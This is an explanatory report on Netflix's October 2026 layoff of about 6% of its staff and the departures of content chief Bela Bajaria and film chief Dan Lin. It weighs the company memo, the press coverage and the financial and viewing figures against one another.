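# Netflix's October 2026 job cuts and the removal of film chief Dan Lin

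## What happened, and who was involved

Netflix is an American company that streams series, films, games and live programmes around the world. Subscribers pay a monthly fee, which is lower if they accept advertising. The company licenses part of its catalogue from other studios and commissions the rest. Its own series include *Bridgerton* and *Squid Game*. *KPop Demon Hunters*, an animated film on the service, won an Academy Award.

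In October 2026 Netflix cut about 1,000 jobs, replaced the executive in charge of all its programmes and removed the head of its film division. It announced the three changes in six days, the last one the day before its quarterly results.

### The people and their posts

Ted Sarandos and Greg Peters run Netflix as co-chief executives. Sarandos comes from the content side. Netflix recounted when he became co-CEO in 2020 that Reed Hastings, the co-founder who ran the company in its early years, met him in 1999 and wanted his knowledge of the video rental market. Peters comes from product and technology. According to Deloitte's short biography *Greg Peters*, he joined in 2008 from a consumer electronics job and served as chief product officer and chief operating officer before he became co-CEO in January 2023. Hastings became executive chairman at the same time, according to Netflix's announcement.

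The chief content officer oversees all Netflix series, films and live programmes, and reports to Sarandos. Sarandos once had the job and kept it when he first became co-CEO. Bela Bajaria had held it since January 2023 (Constantin, *Netflix names ex-Disney TV boss Peter Rice chief content officer*, 2026) and had spent nearly ten years at the company. Under her, Netflix moved into live sport and events, including deals with the wrestling company WWE and the National Football League, according to The Straits Times' *Netflix names former Disney executive Rice as new content chief* (2026).

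The film chief works under the chief content officer, runs the film division and decides which films to approve for production. Dan Lin held this post with the title chairman of film, according to C21Media's *Netflix film boss Dan Lin becomes latest exec shown the door*. He succeeded Scott Stuber in April 2024, according to The A.V. Club's *Netflix lays off film head Dan Lin*, after years building Rideback, the production company behind the *Lego* films and *Aladdin*. Bajaria had helped recruit him. Reuters reported in *Netflix film division boss to exit in second senior departure* (2026) that he had led the division for nearly three years, but April 2024 to October 2026 is about two and a half.

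The line of command therefore ran from Lin to Bajaria to Sarandos. Peters, Sarandos's equal in rank, was not in it.

Peter Rice took Bajaria's place in that line. Netflix (2026) announced in a press release on October 15 that he would be responsible for scripted and unscripted series, film and live events in every region. He had been chairman of Walt Disney Television, where he oversaw more than 300 shows a year, and before that president of 21st Century Fox. He had also run Fox Searchlight Pictures, which released *Slumdog Millionaire*, *Juno* and *Little Miss Sunshine*, and before that worked on the first *X-Men* as a production executive at Twentieth Century Fox. Bob Chapek, then Disney's chief executive, ousted him in 2022. Constantin reported that he had since worked as a producer, including on *28 Years Later*.

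Rice is Netflix's permanent chief content officer. He is also running the film division directly until Netflix names a new film chief, who will report to him. Condensed accounts of the week can wrongly suggest that he is only the interim head of all content, or that Netflix hired him to replace Lin.

### The sequence of events

| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, October 12 | Sarandos reportedly tells Bajaria that she is losing her job | Press report |
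| Wednesday, October 14 | Netflix tells staff that it is laying off about 6% of them | Internal memo |
| Thursday, October 15 | Netflix announces Bajaria's exit and Rice's appointment | Press release |
| Monday, October 19 | Netflix confirms that Lin will leave | Company statement |
| Tuesday, October 20 | Third-quarter results due after US markets close | Company schedule |
| Monday, October 26 | Rice starts as chief content officer | Press release |
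| Monday, November 30 | Rice tells staff that Pam Abdy and Michael De Luca, former heads of film at Warner Bros., are joining | Internal memo |
| Monday, December 7 | Abdy and De Luca due to start | Press report |

The earliest date is the least certain. Within hours of the announcement about Rice, Goldberg (2026), in *Bela Bajaria Was Fired Monday. Next Week Netflix Faces Wall Street*, reported that Sarandos had told Bajaria of the change on Monday, two days before the layoffs, with Rice already lined up. Netflix has a reason to be vague about this date, since it bears on whether she left or lost her job. Still, the report fits what came next, because by Thursday the company had a successor, his first day and statements from both men ready for release. Companies seldom fill such a senior post in three days, so Sarandos must have been talking to Rice before the layoffs became public, whatever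 he told Bajaria on Monday.

On Wednesday the two co-CEOs sent staff a memo about the layoffs. Jayaprakash and Mehraj (2026), in *Netflix cuts about 6% of jobs in biggest layoff since 2022*, cited its figure of roughly 1,000 employees. Puck, an American newsletter company that covers Hollywood and business, had reported earlier in the month that layoffs were coming. It was also the first to report Bajaria's exit the day after the memo.

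Netflix dismissed Lin over the following weekend. Variety's sources said it happened at the start of the weekend and expected him to speak to his teams on Monday, the day Netflix confirmed his departure. Rice's first day was a week later, so Netflix had assigned him the film division before he joined the company.

The quarterly results were due the next afternoon. Sarandos spent part of that day explaining his choice of Rice and described the industry's reaction as "nothing short of overwhelming" (Fuster, 2026, *Ted Sarandos Explains Why He Chose Peter Rice*).

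Variety had also expected Netflix to announce Lin's successor within days, but Netflix did not. On October 27, the day after Rice started, the columnist Rushfield (2026), in *Netflix's Next Film Chief*, was still assessing the contenders' chances. At the end of November, Netflix hired Abdy and De Luca to run a new production label, a unit inside the studio that makes its own films under its own leaders. The A.V. Club's *Netflix scoops up ex-Warner Bros. execs Pam Abdy and Mike De Luca* stated that the pair would not replace Lin. Taylor (2026), in *Pam Abdy and Michael De Luca to Form New Production Label*, gave the label's planned output as five films a year. It was unclear whether these films would have a theatrical window, the period in which a film plays only in cinemas before subscribers can stream it.

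### Three events that headlines merge

Much of the coverage treated the layoffs, Bajaria's replacement and Lin's removal as one event. The A.V. Club reported in *Netflix dumps the person responsible for pretty much all its TV shows* that Bajaria lost her job in the "massive round of recent layoffs". Four days later, it described Lin as the latest big name in the same restructuring, and inferred from the number of senior departures that Netflix's ambitions required big cuts.

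That inference fails once the events are considered separately. A layoff ordinarily eliminates the job, which saves the employer the salary. But Netflix immediately filled Bajaria's job with a man who had run a larger television business than most of his rivals, and he was probably expensive to hire. Netflix also kept Lin's job and said it would name someone to do it. Sarandos therefore probably didn't make these two changes to reduce the payroll.

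The layoffs also fell mostly on other parts of the company. Netflix's leaders told employees in a memo that the cuts would affect product, technology, legal and human resources teams, according to CBS News' *Netflix is cutting 6% of its workforce as its revenue growth slows*. Both co-CEOs signed the memo. Sarandos wrote to staff separately about the change of content chief, focusing on the quality of the slate, especially in the United States and Canada.

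It is partly understandable that reporters confused the layoffs with the executive departures. ABC News' *Netflix is laying off 6% of its workforce* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the layoffs as part of wider organizational changes, which could mean almost anything that happened that week. Fuster (2026), in *Netflix Chief Content Officer Bela Bajaria Out*, was more careful, reporting Bajaria's exit alongside the layoffs and the structural changes still to come without counting her among the 1,000. The events may well share a cause. Reuters reported Lin's departure amid concern about slowing engagement, the amount of time subscribers spend watching Netflix, and the same concern applied to the company as a whole. But a shared cause would need evidence for each decision, beyond the fact that they came in the same week.

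### "Would leave" or "laid off"

Netflix said that Lin "would leave". The A.V. Club's headline said the company was laying him off. C21Media's headline said he was "shown the door", though its summary said more mildly that he was exiting his role. Descriptions of Bajaria's departure also differed. The press release said she "is leaving", while Goldberg's headline said she was fired.

Netflix's statement that Lin was leaving is consistent with either a resignation or a dismissal, and companies tend to use neutral wording for senior people to avoid an argument. Variety's sources said that the company let him go, and the circumstances support their account. His superior had lost her post days earlier, and Netflix had no successor ready, which would be odd if both sides had planned the departure well in advance. Dismissal is therefore much more likely than resignation. "Removed" or "dismissed"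 is a better description than "laid off", because Netflix kept the position.

Netflix is unusually open about dismissing people who do their jobs well. Its managers apply a "keeper test", asking whether they would fight to keep each employee. The test reflects Netflix's belief that a team's "talent density", or share of exceptional people, matters more than its size. Lichtenberg (2026), in *25 years ago, Netflix laid off a third of its employees*, traced this belief to the cuts of 2001. An executive can therefore lose a job at Netflix without a scandal or an obvious failure, and outsiders can infer little about the reason from the dismissal alone.

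### What kinds of evidence there are

Company documents are the most reliable source for dates, posts and the number of jobs cut, because Netflix controls those facts and employees would soon notice a false one. They are less reliable on motive, because executives choose what goes into them. Netflix's press release, for example, summarizes Rice's career without saying how his time at Disney ended. Outsiders can use financial and viewing figures to measure the pressure on the company, but not to trace a particular dismissal to it. Accounts of what executives said to one another in private come largely from unnamed sources, whose identities the reporter knows but does not publish. Readers cannot check these sources' positions or motives, and even well-placed reporting can be wrong, as the forecast of a quick successor to Lin was. Anyone can judge from Lin's films, their audiences and their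 reviews whether Netflix had grounds to remove him, but not whether it acted on those grounds. Research on AI and jobs is the least directly connected to the events. Economists can estimate how much of an engineer's or a lawyer's work current AI could do, but connecting that estimate to the people who lost their jobs on October 14 would require evidence from inside Netflix.

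## What company documents show about the job cuts

The main company document on the layoffs is the memo that Sarandos and Peters sent to staff on Wednesday, October 14. Netflix declined to comment further when CBS News asked about the cuts, so the memo is nearly all the explanation the company gave that day.

### The reasons in the memo

Netflix's co-CEOs, Sarandos and Peters, opened their message to staff by saying that they were making "a number of organizational changes" and would let go of roughly 6% of their colleagues as a result. *Netflix Layoffs Hit Animation As Streamer Cuts 1,000 Jobs* (Lang, 2026) printed this opening the next day. They gave a second reason in a later paragraph, which The A.V. Club's *Netflix axes 1,000 jobs* (2026) took from The Hollywood Reporter. They wrote that Netflix's mission is ambitious and requires them "to be disciplined about where we prioritize our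 people and resources". They promised to keep investing aggressively in "high-impact areas", which would mean "making focused choices across the business".

A company may cut jobs because it is reorganizing or because its priorities have changed. In a reorganization, for example, two teams might merge and need only one manager. When priorities change, a company may close a team that was doing useful work to spend the money elsewhere. The passages the press quoted do not identify any team that Netflix merged, project that it dropped or area that would receive the money, so staff could not tell from them which reason applied to whom.

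Events outside the memo lend some support to both. Netflix had begun to reorganize its product side in February, when it promoted Elizabeth Stone, its chief technology officer, to run product, engineering and data. Soon afterwards it cut several dozen product jobs, mostly in middle management and administration, according to Mediaweek's *Netflix slashes product team roles amid leadership reshuffle* (2026), which relied on Deadline's unnamed sources. Within six days of the October layoffs, Jinny Howe had restructured the scripted series team for the United States and Canada and promoted two people in it, according to Cobb's *Netflix’s Jinny Howe Restructures US and Canada Scripted Series Team* (2026). No comparable evidence has come out about the legal and human resources teams.

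Sarandos had told a Bloomberg conference two weeks earlier that live sport, podcasts and video games would help to raise customers' interest, according to *Netflix cuts of film and TV executives hint at programming woes* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Those are the most likely candidates for the "high-impact areas". But he also said that Netflix would win or lose on its films and series, and the layoffs included people who worked on both. The layoffs do not necessarily contradict his statement, because a studio can employ fewer executives and still spend more on programmes.

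### The claim that business was strong

Sarandos and Peters also told staff that the business was "strong and growing" and on track to meet its full-year forecast. The claim about the forecast is more specific than "strong", because Netflix has given investors the figures, which they can compare with the results a few months later. If the two chief executives had expected to miss the forecast, it would have been reckless to tell 16,000 people otherwise in a memo that was almost certain to leak. Their statement is therefore fairly good evidence that no sudden shortfall forced the cuts.

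It is weaker evidence that all was well, because a company can meet a forecast that disappointed investors. ABC News reported that Netflix's forecast for the third quarter had fallen below Wall Street's expectations. Sarandos had also been blunter at the Bloomberg conference than in the quoted passages of the memo. "Overall, we're not growing as fast as I want us to," he said, before adding that the business was growing fine. Impatience with the pace of growth is at least as plausible a motive for the cuts as discipline.

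Lang suspected another motive, that Netflix had timed the layoffs to please the stock market before its results on October 20. The co-CEOs did say they had to "keep delivering" for investors, whom they listed after members, partners and employees. But Jayaprakash and Mehraj recorded a rise of only 0.7% in the shares that day, which is too small to be much evidence either way. A company that has decided on layoffs also has an ordinary reason to announce them before a results call, where analysts would otherwise ask about the rumours.

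Puck reported on Friday, October 9 that Netflix was preparing to cut about 5% of its workforce and might announce the cuts the following week, according to *Netflix Reportedly Planning Layoffs Affecting 5% of Workforce* (2026). Puck's sources were right about the timing and nearly right about the size, so the plan must have been well advanced five days before Netflix told its staff.

### How many people lost their jobs

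Sarandos and Peters gave the size of the cuts as a percentage, "roughly 6%", at the start of the memo. Reporters may have calculated the familiar figure of 1,000 themselves. Netflix had about 16,000 full-time employees at the end of 2025. Six percent of that is 960 people, which fits the "nearly 1,000" in the Associated Press story published by ABC News. Cutting 1,000 people would be 6.25%, which also fits "roughly 6%".

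The workforce had probably grown a little by October. The A.V. Club's *Layoffs are coming for Netflix, too* (2026) equated the rumoured 5% with roughly 850 jobs, which implies a workforce of about 17,000. Cutting 6% of that would remove about 1,020 people. If "roughly 6%" means 5.5% to 6.5%, and the workforce was between 16,000 and 17,000, Netflix cut between about 900 and 1,100 people. This figure probably excludes contractors and others not on the regular staff, since the co-CEOs wrote of their "colleagues" and the 16,000 includes only full-time employees.

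A firmer count could come from layoff notices. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large American employers to give workers and the state 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. California, where Netflix has its headquarters, has a stricter law. A notice lists the site, the job titles and the number of people in each, all of which the memo left out. Reporters covering the layoffs relied instead on the memo and their own contacts, and neither the Associated Press nor Reuters gave a breakdown by place or occupation. Betz (2026) noted in *Netflix reportedly cutting about 1,000 jobs in largest round of layoffs* that the cuts were worldwide, so even a full set of American notices would cover only part of the total.

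The two agencies gave no severance terms either. The terms would help to explain the company's thinking, because a company that mainly wanted to cut costs before the end of the year would gain little by paying people several months' salary to leave. The co-CEOs reaffirmed the 2026 forecast in the same memo, so they presumably expected to absorb the cost of severance.

### Which teams lost the most

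Sarandos and Peters wrote that the cuts would have "the greatest impact" on the product, technology, legal and human resources teams. Product and technology staff build and run the service, including the app, its recommendations and the systems that deliver video. Lawyers at a company like Netflix do work such as negotiating and checking contracts with studios, actors and sports leagues. Human resources staff handle hiring, pay and dismissals.

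Jayaprakash and Mehraj paraphrased the memo's "greatest impact" as "the bulk of the job cuts". That is probably right, but it is a stronger claim than the memo's. "Greatest impact" could refer to the number of people or to the share of each team. For example, if the four teams together employed 7,000 people and lost 490 (7%), while the rest of the company employed 9,000 and lost 510 (just under 6%), the four teams would have lost a larger share of their staff but accounted for less than half of the cuts.

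Mediaweek's February report put the product division at about 6,000 employees, more than a third of the company. If Netflix had spread the October cuts evenly, the division would have lost roughly 360 people. If its share was above average, as the memo suggests, it lost more. The legal and human resources teams are surely far smaller, so they could have lost a large part of their staff and still added little to the total.

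### October 14 and the names in the press

The memo went out on Wednesday morning. The Wall Street Journal reported it first, and Betz's story was online by 10:13 a.m. in New York (7:13 a.m. in Los Angeles). Some California staff may therefore have read about the layoffs in the news before they started work.

Within half an hour, at 7:39 a.m. in Los Angeles, Chitwood (2026) reported in *Netflix Film VP Doug Belgrad Out as Part of Layoffs* that the company had cut Doug Belgrad, a vice president in the film division and the first prominent person named. Belgrad had worked for many years at Sony Pictures and became president of Columbia Pictures there in 2011. Lin hired him soon after taking over as film chief, and Chitwood described him as Lin's right-hand man. In two years he oversaw *Happy Gilmore 2*, *The Rip*, *War Machine* and the well-reviewed *Train Dreams*. He also helped work out Netflix's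 deal with Sony for the "pay-one" window, the first period in which a subscription service can show a film after its run in cinemas and on sale or rental. Under that partnership, he chose Sony films for Netflix to release as its own.

By 11 a.m., *Netflix Layoffs* (Bastidas, 2026) listed six people from the television side. Lisa Lang McMullen, Andrew McQuinn, Carolina Garcia and James Oh were directors, and Jason Pan and Aaron Davidson were managers. Garcia had worked on *Stranger Things* and *13 Reasons Why*, and Davidson managed adult animated comedy. Lang, citing The Hollywood Reporter, added Dan Evans, a manager of original animation. The Straits Times also mentioned cuts among staff who developed series, bought independent films and handled publicity, but did not name them.

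These reports name eight people, less than 1% of the total, all of whom worked in film or television. Belgrad was the only one ranked vice president or higher. The reports name no one from the product, technology, legal or human resources teams.

The imbalance arose because Netflix published no list, so the names that came out were those that reporters' Hollywood contacts could supply. Bastidas and Chitwood write for TheWrap and Lang for Cartoon Brew, trade publications for people who make films and series. Their readers pitch projects to executives like Garcia and need to know when one of them has left. The reporters know agents and producers who will pass on such news within minutes, whereas few people outside Netflix would recognize the name of an engineer or an employment lawyer there.

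General news coverage then repeated the trade press's emphasis. The Straits Times opened with the film and television executives and, in its headline, treated their departures as a hint of "programming woes". It mentioned only several paragraphs later that the layoffs fell more heavily on other departments. A shortage of hits might explain why Netflix let go of people who choose series, but it explains much less well why the company needed fewer lawyers, unless the shortage slowed growth and slower growth led the co-CEOs to cut costs everywhere. It also doesn't easily explain Belgrad's departure, since Chitwood credited him with several hits and a steadier supply of films. His closeness to Lin, whom Netflix removed within the week, may have mattered more than his films.

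The co-CEOs later took questions at an all-staff meeting. mxdwn Movies' *Massive Netflix Layoffs Include Top Executives, Following Lowest Quarterly Revenue* (2026) reported that Peters told employees the job cuts were over for the time being. The reported statement included no end date, so it does not rule out another round in the spring. mxdwn Movies also quoted a staff memo in which Sarandos and Peters called on employees to "step up and meet the moment". The article did not date the memo, which may be later than the one of October 14.

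### How October compares with earlier rounds

Netflix last made large cuts in 2022. The company had just lost 200,000 subscribers in a quarter, its first loss in a decade, and its shares had fallen nearly 38% on the news, according to *New Netflix layoffs open old wounds for jilted employees* (Berger, 2022). The cuts began in late April with about 25 marketing staff and contractors. At least ten were full-time writers and editors at Tudum, Netflix's website for fans, and they had no warning.

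Two larger rounds followed. In the first, Netflix laid off about 150 full-time employees, most of them in the United States, and 70 part-time employees, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Netflix Sees What’s Next with New Policy Addressing Employee Activism*. Jayaprakash and Mehraj put the total for both rounds at about 450 jobs. The A.V. Club gave a range of 450 to 500, which may include the smaller cut in April. Netflix had about 11,300 full-time employees at the start of that year, so 450 jobs equaled about 4% of that number.

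In 2001, Netflix laid off around 40 people, a third of its roughly 120 employees. It was then a three-year-old business that sent DVDs by post.

| Round | Jobs cut | Workforce before | Share | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 40 | About 120 | 33% | Venture funding had dried up |
| 2022, two main rounds | About 450 | About 11,300 | 4% | First loss of subscribers in a decade |
| October 2026 | About 1,000 | About 16,000 | 6% | Profitable, but growing more slowly |

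October's layoffs cut more than twice as many jobs as those in 2022, but only about one and a half times as large a share of the workforce. Reuters and some other outlets called them the biggest since 2022, which understates them, because they were larger than the 2022 cuts by both measures.

### Talent density and the keeper test

Netflix's managers trace the company's culture to its layoffs in 2001, a story Lichtenberg retold on the day of the October layoffs. When the dot-com boom collapsed, investors stopped funding young internet companies, and Netflix could no longer pay everyone. Hastings and his head of human resources, Patty McCord, agonized over whom to keep. Hastings expected morale to collapse among those who remained, but it rose even though they were doing far more work, and he asked McCord to find out why.

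McCord said the layoffs had raised the average quality of the staff. She and Hastings had kept the people they rated most highly, so those who remained worked only with colleagues of that standard. They spent less time on friction, and the smaller team got more done. McCord called this talent density. Once Netflix had money to hire again, the idea led her to stop assuming that a team of four engineers should grow to eight. According to Hastings, the keeper test also came from these layoffs. Under the test, managers routinely decide whom to keep, as he and McCord had once done in an emergency.

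Hastings made the idea famous in August 2009, when he published a 125-page slide presentation on the company's culture. Netflix has revised it several times since, and employees left more than 1,500 comments on one draft, according to Netflix's *Sharing Our Latest Culture Memo*. The current version compares the company to a professional sports team, where long service does not earn anyone a place.

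The story deserves some caution because it comes from the two people who chose whom to dismiss, and their evidence is the mood of those who stayed, which may have been partly relief. The culture also began before the layoffs. Lichtenberg cites Gina Keating's book *Netflixed* for the view that Hastings was already replacing a loose group of creative founders with experienced executives, preferably ones trained in engineering or mathematics. Whatever effect the layoffs had, the company was then small enough for two people to assess every employee individually, which no one can do with 16,000.

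Netflix's 2001 layoff is also a poor guide to the October 2026 cuts. In 2001 Netflix was short of money and had to cut jobs. It could choose whose jobs to cut, but the money it had left determined how many. In 2026 it was profitable and could have kept everyone, so the co-CEOs had to justify having a layoff at all, and they cited "discipline". The quoted passages don't explain why the right figure was 6% rather than 3% or 10%.

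Lichtenberg noted that Sarandos and Peters had not presented the cuts as an effort to raise talent density, and the pattern of the layoffs suggests they were right not to. Managers who apply the keeper test can dismiss a weak employee at any time, and there is no obvious reason why the people they would not fight to keep would be concentrated in four departments. Layoffs concentrated by department look more like a decision about how much of each kind of work Netflix wants to pay for.

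Another part of McCord's account fits the cuts better. She also spoke of parting with "wonderful, talented people" whose skills no longer matched the work ahead, and of giving them severance instead of a plan to improve their performance. Hastings went further in a recent interview, recalling that the success of 2001 had made him wonder about laying off a third of the staff every year, though he quickly called this impractical. A large layoff in a profitable year is weaker evidence of hidden trouble at Netflix than at most companies, because the people who built Netflix have long argued that cutting good employees can improve it.

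### From the memo to the list of names

Netflix has not disclosed how it divided the 6% cut among departments or how each department chose whom to dismiss, and its memo is consistent with several methods. The co-CEOs may have given every team a target, or they may have chosen projects to end and cut the jobs attached to them. Managers may have selected people by role, by salary or by the keeper test.

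Netflix was more forthcoming about layoffs at its animation studio during a reorganization ahead of 2023. In a memo that Cartoon Brew published, the executives in charge told staff that those layoffs were "not about individuals' performance". The quoted parts of the October memo contain no such assurance. Leaving it out may have been an oversight, or the co-CEOs may have known that performance had counted in some cases. Whether it did matters a good deal to an engineer looking for a new job.

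Executives would also be unlikely to tell staff in a memo that they had hired too many people, feared a rival's success or could now automate part of the work, even if one of these were true. A company writes such memos for investors and possibly a court as well as for staff, so it will prefer a phrase such as "focused choices", which is hard to prove false.

Part of the explanation can be checked against Netflix's later filings, which will include its annual headcount. If the company was moving resources from some areas to others, headcount should recover as the favoured areas hire. If it stays near 15,000 while profit rises, the layoffs will look more like plain cost-cutting.

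## What the financial and viewing figures show

The co-CEOs told staff that the business was strong and growing, and the accounts Netflix published before and after the layoffs support that. But investors were unhappy because revenue growth had slowed in each quarter of 2026 and total viewing was barely higher than a year earlier.

### Growth was slowing before the cuts

Between April and June 2026, Netflix took in $12.56 billion, 13% more than a year earlier, and made a profit of $3.4 billion, up 9%. Revenue matched the company's forecast, according to Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business but before interest and tax, was slightly better than forecast.

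Netflix's third-quarter forecast disappointed investors. The company expected revenue to grow by 11.7%, to $12.86 billion, with an operating margin of 33.2%. The forecast was below analysts' estimates for revenue, operating income and margin (S&P Global, 2026).

| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Growth on a year earlier | Operating margin | Profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 11.51 | 17.2% | 28.2% | 2.55 |
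| Q4 2025 | 12.05 | 17.6% | 24.5% | 2.42 |
| Q1 2026 | 12.25 | 16.2% | 32.3% | 5.28 |
| Q2 2026 | 12.56 | 13.4% | 33.4% | 3.40 |
| Q3 2026 | 12.87 | 11.8% | 34.6% | 3.66 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 13.44 | 11.5% | 26% | 2.79 |

Revenue growth fell furthest in the United States and Canada, from 18% at the end of 2025 to 10% in the second quarter of 2026. The two countries bring in 43% of Netflix's revenue, so a slowdown there matters more than one elsewhere. Some of the slowdown may be temporary, because a recent price rise affected revenue for only part of the quarter.

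Netflix's leaders expected the slowdown. The company tells investors that it publishes the same forecasts it uses internally, so Sarandos and Peters knew by mid-July that growth would drop below 12%. The year as a whole was also on track, as the memo had said. In January, Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) forecast 2026 revenue of $50.7 billion to $51.7 billion. By October the forecast was $51.1 billion, close to the middle of that range. Manfredi (2026), in *Netflix Warns of Disappointing Q4 Revenue As Growth Questions Remain*, placed the same figure at the lower end of the company's guidance, which is also correct, because Netflix had narrowed the range to $51.0 billion to $51.4 billion in July.

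### The results that followed the layoffs

Netflix published its third-quarter results on October 20, six days after the layoffs. Profit rose 44% to $3.66 billion and operating income rose 37% to $4.46 billion, according to Xinhua's *Netflix Q3 net profit rises nearly 44 pct* (2026). Those increases overstate the company's growth, because a tax expense in Brazil had held down profit in the same quarter of 2025, as Netflix's *Q3 25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) explained. Operating income was $2.91 billion in the third quarter of 2024, which the expense did not distort, and has since grown by about 24% a year, which is still fast.

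In July Netflix said it was on track for about $3 billion of advertising revenue in 2026, roughly double the previous year's. In October it lowered the forecast to about $2.7 billion, blaming delays in introducing some advertising products. Subscription revenue beat expectations, which helped keep total revenue on course. ABC News' *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (2026) quoted Ross Benes, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, who found the lower estimate concerning because Netflix needs sources of revenue beyond subscriptions. He thought a new content strategy would be "a worthwhile start" but not enough.

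Netflix's shares fell 4% to 7% after the announcement, depending on the report. The figures probably differ because reporters checked the after-hours price at different times. The shares had already lost about a quarter of their value since the start of the year. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told ABC News of four worries: soft engagement, slowing revenue growth, a slower expected rise in margins and the changes among content executives. His concern about the executive changes is some evidence against the view that Netflix replaced Bajaria to reassure the stock market.

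Netflix said in its October letter that the job cuts would lower its fourth-quarter operating margin by about 1.2 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Netflix Forecasts 26% Fourth-Quarter Margin With Job-Cut Impact* (2026). On forecast revenue of $13.44 billion, that is about $160 million, or $160,000 for each of the 1,000 jobs. Most of it is presumably severance. The full cost is higher if Netflix had already subtracted the wages it would save before the end of December.

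Netflix could easily cover the $160 million cost of the layoffs. Its third-quarter operating income had beaten its own forecast by about $190 million, and it left its forecast for the full-year margin at 31.5%. The layoffs also do not fully explain the weak fourth-quarter profit forecast, which was 67 cents a share against the 73 cents that analysts had predicted. Spread over roughly 4.2 billion shares, the cost of the layoffs is less than 4 cents a share before tax, so the forecast would have fallen short without them.

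EconoTimes also reported Netflix's explanation that the staffing changes would support investment in its service, which adds little to the memo. *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results* (Stout, 2026) reports that the letter contained no explanation for the change of content chief. On the earnings call, however, the co-CEOs pointed to a soft American market. Sarandos said, "I know that we could do better," and wanted to raise the standard of the programmes, above all in the United States, which is a reason to change the person who chooses them.

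### Low revenue and slow growth

mxdwn Movies published its story about the layoffs under a headline saying that they followed Netflix's "lowest quarterly revenue". The opposite is true. The $12.87 billion that Netflix took in between July and September was the most it had ever earned in a quarter. The writer may have meant the lowest revenue growth, a much more defensible claim, since Stout described the 11.8% increase as the slowest in three years.

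Netflix's revenue was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, but more slowly than a year earlier. It was $1.36 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, when the year-over-year increase had been $1.69 billion. The percentage growth rate therefore fell because the increase itself was smaller, not only because it was measured against a larger total.

The figures also give little support to an unnamed insider's prediction of Netflix's worst quarter in five years. Operating income in the third quarter was a record. Growth was weak, perhaps the slowest in three years, but that would mean it had been slower earlier in the five-year period. That period also includes early 2022, when Netflix lost subscribers for the first time in a decade. The fourth quarter is unlikely to prove the prediction right, because Netflix expects 11.5% growth and a higher profit than a year earlier. The insider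 may have meant something narrower, such as American viewing or the number of new hits. In that case the prediction could still be right, but Netflix does not publish the quarterly figures needed to check it.

### How much people watch

Netflix measures engagement mainly in hours watched. Its report *What We Watched* gives the worldwide total and figures for individual titles. In the first half of 2026, members watched more than 97 billion hours, 2% more than a year earlier, after growth of 1.5% in 2025. Netflix called its engagement healthy and noted that it had competed with the Winter Olympics and the football World Cup.

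Viewing has grown more slowly than memberships. Netflix passed 325 million paid memberships late in 2025, and S&P Global put the total at 335.7 million in the middle of 2026. Memberships grew by about 3% in roughly half a year, while viewing took a full year to grow by 2%, so the average member must be watching less. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the average member's monthly viewing had dropped from 66 hours in the first half of 2023 to about 49, according to Stout. Dividing 97 billion hours by about 330 million memberships and six months also gives 49 hours.

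The fall in average viewing per membership since 2023 probably overstates the change in people's habits. That year, Netflix began making households that used someone else's password pay for their own subscription. When such a household signs up, the same hours of viewing are split between two memberships, so the average falls even if nobody watches less.

Investors treat viewing time as a sign of future revenue. People who hardly use a service are more likely to cancel it and less likely to accept a higher price. Netflix also shows advertisements during programmes, so when people watch less, it has less advertising to sell.

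In the first half of 2026, Netflix earned about 26 cents for every hour that members watched, up from 23 cents a year earlier. Revenue grew by 15% and viewing by only 2%, so nearly all the revenue growth came from earning more per hour, through higher prices, more memberships and more advertising. Netflix can continue this way for some time if subscribers find the service cheap for what they get, but not indefinitely if each of them watches less every year.

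Fewer subscribers were cancelling in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Netflix Says Member Churn Improved Year Over Year in Third Quarter* (2026), so they have not so far reacted as investors fear. This is probably the best evidence against the gloomier reading of the viewing figures, since viewing time is supposed to predict cancellations.

Netflix also argues that some hours are worth more than others. Live programmes account for just over 5% of its content spending and only about 1% of viewing, yet live events produced six of its ten best days for new sign-ups in the last five years. Netflix's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the company's measure of engagement quality reached a record in the first quarter. The argument about live events is a good one, but the internal measure is of little use to outsiders because they cannot check it.

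From 2027 Netflix will publish *What We Watched*, its report on viewing hours, once a year instead of twice, and separately from its financial results. The company said it wanted investors to concentrate on revenue and operating profit. Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings* (2026) observed that Netflix was once again playing down a measure it had previously highlighted. Investors had some reason for suspicion, since companies rarely choose to publish their best numbers less often. *What We Watched* also leaves out time spent on games, so nobody can use it to settle the reported dispute inside Netflix about them.

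### Netflix and YouTube

Nielsen, an American audience-measurement company, provides figures from outside Netflix. Its monthly report, *The Gauge*, estimates how Americans divide their television viewing time among broadcast channels, cable and streaming services. *Explaining Media Distributor Gauge* (Rijo, 2026) describes a companion ranking that groups the viewing by parent company.

Rijo (2026) reported in *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge* that YouTube took a record 15.8% of American television time in August 2026, about twice Netflix's share. That puts Netflix at roughly 8%. All streaming services together had 49.6%. YouTube's share had been 14% in July, according to Manfredi (2026) in *YouTube Extends Streaming Lead With 14% of TV Viewership in July*.

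YouTube's share of television viewing rose in August partly because total viewing fell by 4.4% after the World Cup ended. If Americans had watched as much YouTube as in July, its share would still have risen to about 14.6%. The rest of the increase suggests that they watched more YouTube, provided that Nielsen calculated both months in the same way.

Nielsen's method was under dispute in 2026. Nielsen planned to recalibrate *The Gauge* with better estimates of the total audience, according to MediaPost's *Streaming Climbs To 48.5%, Per Last Lame Duck Edition Of Nielsen's 'Gauge'* (2026). In late October it still had no date for publishing the September figures, so there was no public measure of American viewing for the last full month before the layoffs. Netflix's leaders did not need one, because they can see the company's own viewing figures every day.

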